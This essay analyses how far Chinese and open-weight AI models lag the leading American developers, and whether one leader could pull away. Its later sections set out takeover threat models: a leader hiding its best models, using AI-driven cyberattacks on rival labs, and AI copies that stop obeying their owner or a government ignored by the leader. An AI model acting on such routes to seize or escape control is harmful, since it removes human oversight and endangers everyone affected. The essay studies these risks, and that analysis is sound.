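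### The leading American companies

The table gives each developer's best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, using data from late May 2026. It converts the gaps into months at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2 |
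| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 7 |

The scores are too uncertain to rank the top three. OpenAI's true score could be as low as 155.8, which is below Google's and Anthropic's. The table also leaves out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it against the standard GPT-5.5. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 at turning known browser flaws into working attacks (57 percent to 41 percent) but lower on a set of hacking puzzles (66 percent to 71 percent).

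The top score on Epoch AI's index passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026, to OpenAI in March and to Anthropic by June. In three of these five changes, the new leader was ahead by about one point.

A single release can greatly change a developer's position. Measured against a straight trend line through the index, OpenAI was 5.7 months behind in September 2024, when it released its first reasoning models, and 1.6 months ahead that December. Google DeepMind went from 7.2 months behind to 0.6 months ahead within May 2024.

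### Chinese and downloadable models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Companies keep the weights of closed models private and sell access instead. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing open with closed models is partly comparing China with the United States.

Epoch AI found that every model to top its index since 2023 came from the United States. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, about eight months behind the American frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models had narrowed the gap in hacking by July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag for October.

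| Date | Follower | Measured by | Lag in months | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models | Epoch AI | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | – |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | open-weight models | Epoch AI | 3 on average | 7 index points |
| January to September 2025 | open-weight models, hacking only | AISI | 6 to 10 | – |
| January to May 2026 | open-weight models | Epoch AI | 4 on average | 8 index points |
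| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 8 | 460 points on CAISI's scale |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai in Beijing | CAISI | 6 overall, 4 on hacking | – |
| July 2026 | open-weight models, hacking only | AISI | 4 to 7 | – |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 | – |

CAISI's scale works like the Elo scale, so a 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. An eight-month lag can therefore be a large gap in capability.

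Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of method. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's 8-point gap between open and closed models would equal a lag of seven months, but its headline figure is four. Epoch AI gets four months by treating an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is clearly better. When it requires the open model to score higher, the lag rises to six months.

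Developers also release models at intervals, so the lag between them can be measured in more than one way. Suppose a leader's models score 148 in January and 153 in May, and a follower's model scores 150 in July. The follower's model came out two months after the May model and six months after the January one. A straight line between the leader's two scores gives a lag of 4.4 months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 prefers to compare trend lines for this reason.

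The measured gap depends even more on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI, which included tests DeepSeek could not have seen, found a gap of eight months. *How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the private results are probably a better guide to how models perform in real work.

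Some of the smallest estimates of the gap between the United States and China are percentages, but a lead of a few percent can amount to a lag of many months. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's annual AI Index, which called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by only 5 percent, which was equivalent to nearly seven months.

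### Has the gap grown as AI does more of the research?

AI took over a much larger share of Anthropic's research between March and August 2026. If this were helping the leaders pull away, followers should have started to fall further behind.

So far the lag in months has not clearly grown. On Epoch AI's general index it rose slightly, from three months to four, before most of this change took place. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the lag on hacking had "broadly held" since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, four months after the Claude model it matched. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a more pessimistic estimate for China, a lag of up to nine months.

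It is early to look for an effect, though, because research that AI did in August may go into a model that nobody outside the company can test until the following year.

As progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. The length of task that AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, so a follower seven months behind can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the leader can.

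A lag in months measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's current level. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind the first closed model to reach its level of 51 points on Artificial Analysis's index, but the best closed model already had 60.

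Joint British and American tests in July 2026 found a large gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models in one skill, cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the American models could use an average of 20 of 41 browser flaws to run code of their choice, while Kimi K3 could use none. In a 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

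### How followers catch up

Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. OpenAI hid the full chains of reasoning of its first reasoning models, but DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1, by January 2025, four months after OpenAI released them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. It compares DeepSeek's success to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister first ran it in 1954.

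A follower can also train its model on a rival's outputs, a practice often called distillation. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. About 4 billion are enough to pass on much of R1's ability to another model. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in a joint report (2026) that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee also wants tougher measures against Chinese developers, so it is not neutral.

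Anyone can use published methods. Google researchers described the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI used it a year later in the first GPT model. Developers who are behind also publish, so the leaders can copy their methods too. In 2024, for example, DeepSeek described a method of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. Even a partial description can be enough for others to work from. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

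People carry know-how with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it had the top score on Epoch AI's index. Meta hired many researchers from its rivals in 2025, and its Muse Spark was within about four points of the best score in April 2026, although Meta also had plenty of compute. Richer companies also benefit from these moves, since they pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

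### Can these routes make up for a tenfold shortfall in compute?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI concludes that copying and clever engineering probably can't close a gap that large, because both sides can use most of these methods. Methods that both sides adopt leave the relative gap in compute unchanged.

A company short of compute has a reason to take risks on efficient new methods. But finding such methods takes compute too, and AI companies spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Methods like the transformer also favour companies that can afford large training runs.

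Even a company that understood the leader's new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on final training, which suggests that they can't simply copy the leader's methods.

Distillation helps followers much more than leaders, since the leader has nobody better to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold. But it has limits. After training on R1's outputs, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent on a mathematics contest, not far below R1's 80 percent, but a version with 1.5 billion scored only 29 percent. Developers also still have to run their own reinforcement learning to build broad reasoning skills.

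A rough calculation supports Epoch AI's conclusion. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 index points, a follower with a tenth of the compute should be 15 points behind, or about 13 months at the recent pace. The measured gap between open and closed models is 8 points, equivalent to a 3.4-fold difference in compute. Followers would then be making up for about a threefold difference in compute, but not for the remaining 3.4-fold difference.

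Compute alone does not determine which developer leads. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 120 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out less than five months later and scored within one point of Grok 4. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the model was inefficient for its size, but the comparison still shows that a rich developer can waste a lot of compute.

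### Using the leader's newest model to build the next one

The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that recursive self-improvement might even favour a follower. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which helps to train GPT-7, which in turn helps to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then buy access to GPT-8 and use it to build GPT-9, without having paid to train any of the earlier models.

Something like this already happens. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, complains that Chinese companies use American models as tools for their own AI research. But Whitfill's follower gets ahead only if OpenAI makes worse use of GPT-8 than its customers do. OpenAI would have the model first, run it at cost, and know how it was made. Renting GPT-8 therefore seems likely to help a follower stay close to OpenAI but unlikely to help it overtake.

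A leading developer can also keep its best model for its own research and sell only a weaker one, or one that excels at a single narrow job. It could limit how much outsiders use its models, or forbid customers to build competing ones, though such a ban is hard to enforce against people who open accounts under false names. Even with these restrictions, someone could steal the model's weights.

Some evidence indicates how long leading developers hold models back. OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher rose sharply in late July 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, guesses that staff then got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it privately for about six weeks at most, because it was public by early September. Anthropic was more restrictive with Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners in April. AISI notes that Claude Mythos 5,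 from June, is not Anthropic's most capable model.

A head start of six weeks matters little if a new generation of models takes six months to develop. But if the leader kept its best model private for a year, a competitor four months behind the leader's public models would actually be sixteen months behind. The follower Whitfill describes would have no recent model to rent, and nobody outside the leading company could measure the gap.

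Full secrecy would be hard to maintain, because large data centres are visible to satellites and investors usually want evidence of customers. But a company could fund itself by selling weaker models, and as AI replaced its staff, fewer people would know what its best model could do.

Willison also quotes a proposal to reverse the practice. The company with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. This would protect Whitfill's route, but the leader would have to help its rivals overtake it, so it would probably agree only if a law required it to.

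### Who has the chips and the money

The United States and its allies have most advanced chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic also cites an estimate that tighter export controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

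Chinese companies get around part of this shortage. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models on restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. The head of Zhipu, Tang Jie, has still suggested that the gap with the United States may be "actually widening".

Revenue is just as unequal. Z.ai's was $105 million in 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. Even if Z.ai's revenue doubled in 2026, as it has every year since 2022, Anthropic's annual rate would be about 300 times as large. Investors still valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July, so it can raise money without large sales.

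These figures show that one country is ahead and that several rivals within it share the lead. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the large cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4. Google and Amazon also make their own AI chips, so Nvidia alone can't decide who competes.

A follower may not need the best model to take business from the leader. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. A leader that loses those customers has less money for its next model. However, *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes open models as permanently catching up, and warns that a single figure for the gap does not show which abilities they still lack.

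### Can a lead last?

Anthropic argues in *2028* that the United States and its allies could and should lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors. The essay calls for tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models with too little testing, and that a Chinese lead would help an authoritarian government repress people.

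The size of this lead is plausible if the policies work. By the rough calculation above, an 11-fold advantage in compute would give a lead of about 13 months, provided followers could no longer make up any of the gap. That condition would be hard to meet, because export controls can't stop people from learning that something is possible. Anthropic would gain from the rules it recommends, since they would weaken its competitors.

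This lead would belong to a group of countries. The essay describes a competition with no end point, and in its scenario for 2028 a few American companies are at the front, which is far from a single winner. But a 24-month lead would be very large at the present pace. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps growing tenfold a year, the leaders' systems could handle tasks a hundred times as long as the followers' could.

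The AI researcher Beren Millidge contrasts two futures. In what he calls AI monotheism, one AI ends up controlling everything. In AI polytheism, many AIs of roughly similar power compete and cooperate for a long time. He leans weakly towards polytheism, because he thinks a single winner would have to meet several conditions at once.

To become dominant, the leader would have to double its AI's capability many times before the next developer caught up. Training a new model takes three to six months, so a lead of four to eight months allows only one or two new generations. The leader would then have to use its better AI to gain control of its rivals before they caught up. Winning elections or buying up an industry takes years. Millidge considers a cyberattack on rival laboratories the fastest method, and AISI's recent tests make that threat look more serious than it did a year ago.

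He also expects weaker parties to combine against a leader, as players do in strategy games when one of them gets too strong. If a leader had 30 percent of all resources and seven rivals had 10 percent each, the leader could defeat any one of them but still lose to all seven together. This is a good argument if the rivals can see the danger in time. They may not if the leader keeps its best models secret, and some may prefer to buy the leader's AI instead of joining an alliance against it.

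The measured lags fit Millidge's view better for now. They would no longer be reassuring if AI systems could improve a great deal without a new training run, because the leader could then go through many rounds of improvement in a few months.

### When millions of copies count as one entity

Whether millions of copies of one model form one entity depends on who controls them. If one copy of Claude negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, the two share a design and an owner but don't act as one party.

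The company that owns the copies can still have great power over all of them. If it can change every copy overnight, switch off a customer's access or order the copies to put the company's interests first, in a conflict the copies are more like the staff of one very large firm. They may also work together better than human staff, since Millidge expects AI copies to share information far faster than people and to have fewer conflicting private aims.

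Once Moonshot publishes an open-weight model such as Kimi, it can't recall or change the copies that others have downloaded. A million people could run Kimi on their own machines without giving Moonshot any more control over them.

Even a company with full control over every copy of its AI would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense as long as a government could tax it, inspect it or shut it down. If the copies stopped obeying the company but still acted together, the concern would be the AI itself, and who legally owned it would matter little.

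### Signs that a leader is pulling away

One impressive release would not be enough, since rivals have answered such releases within months. These observations would be more convincing:

- **Followers take longer to reach the same capability.** It took three months for an open-weight model to repeat Mythos Preview's first complete attack on The Last Ones. If no rival had solved AISI's Zero Energy network by the end of 2027, the lag behind OpenAI on this skill would be more than a year.
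- **The top score stops changing hands.** It did so five times between November 2025 and June 2026. A developer that stayed on top through two or three new generations of its rivals' models would have something they lacked.
- **The leader improves faster from the same resources.** A steeper trend than its rivals', without a matching rise in its compute, would suggest that its AI was finding improvements that others could not copy.
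- **Rivals fail to reproduce a result they know is possible.** After o1, several companies had their own reasoning models within months. If well-funded companies were still trying after two years, diffusion would have become much weaker.
- **The best models stay private for longer.** This would be most worrying at a company whose staff relied on them for research, and outside testers would need access to notice it.
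- **One owner gets most of the world's AI compute.** At present several American companies each have a large share.
- **The leader gets its way against opposition.** It might dictate terms to its chip suppliers, disable rivals' systems or ignore a government's orders without paying for it. The other signs concern capability, and this one would show that capability had turned into power.
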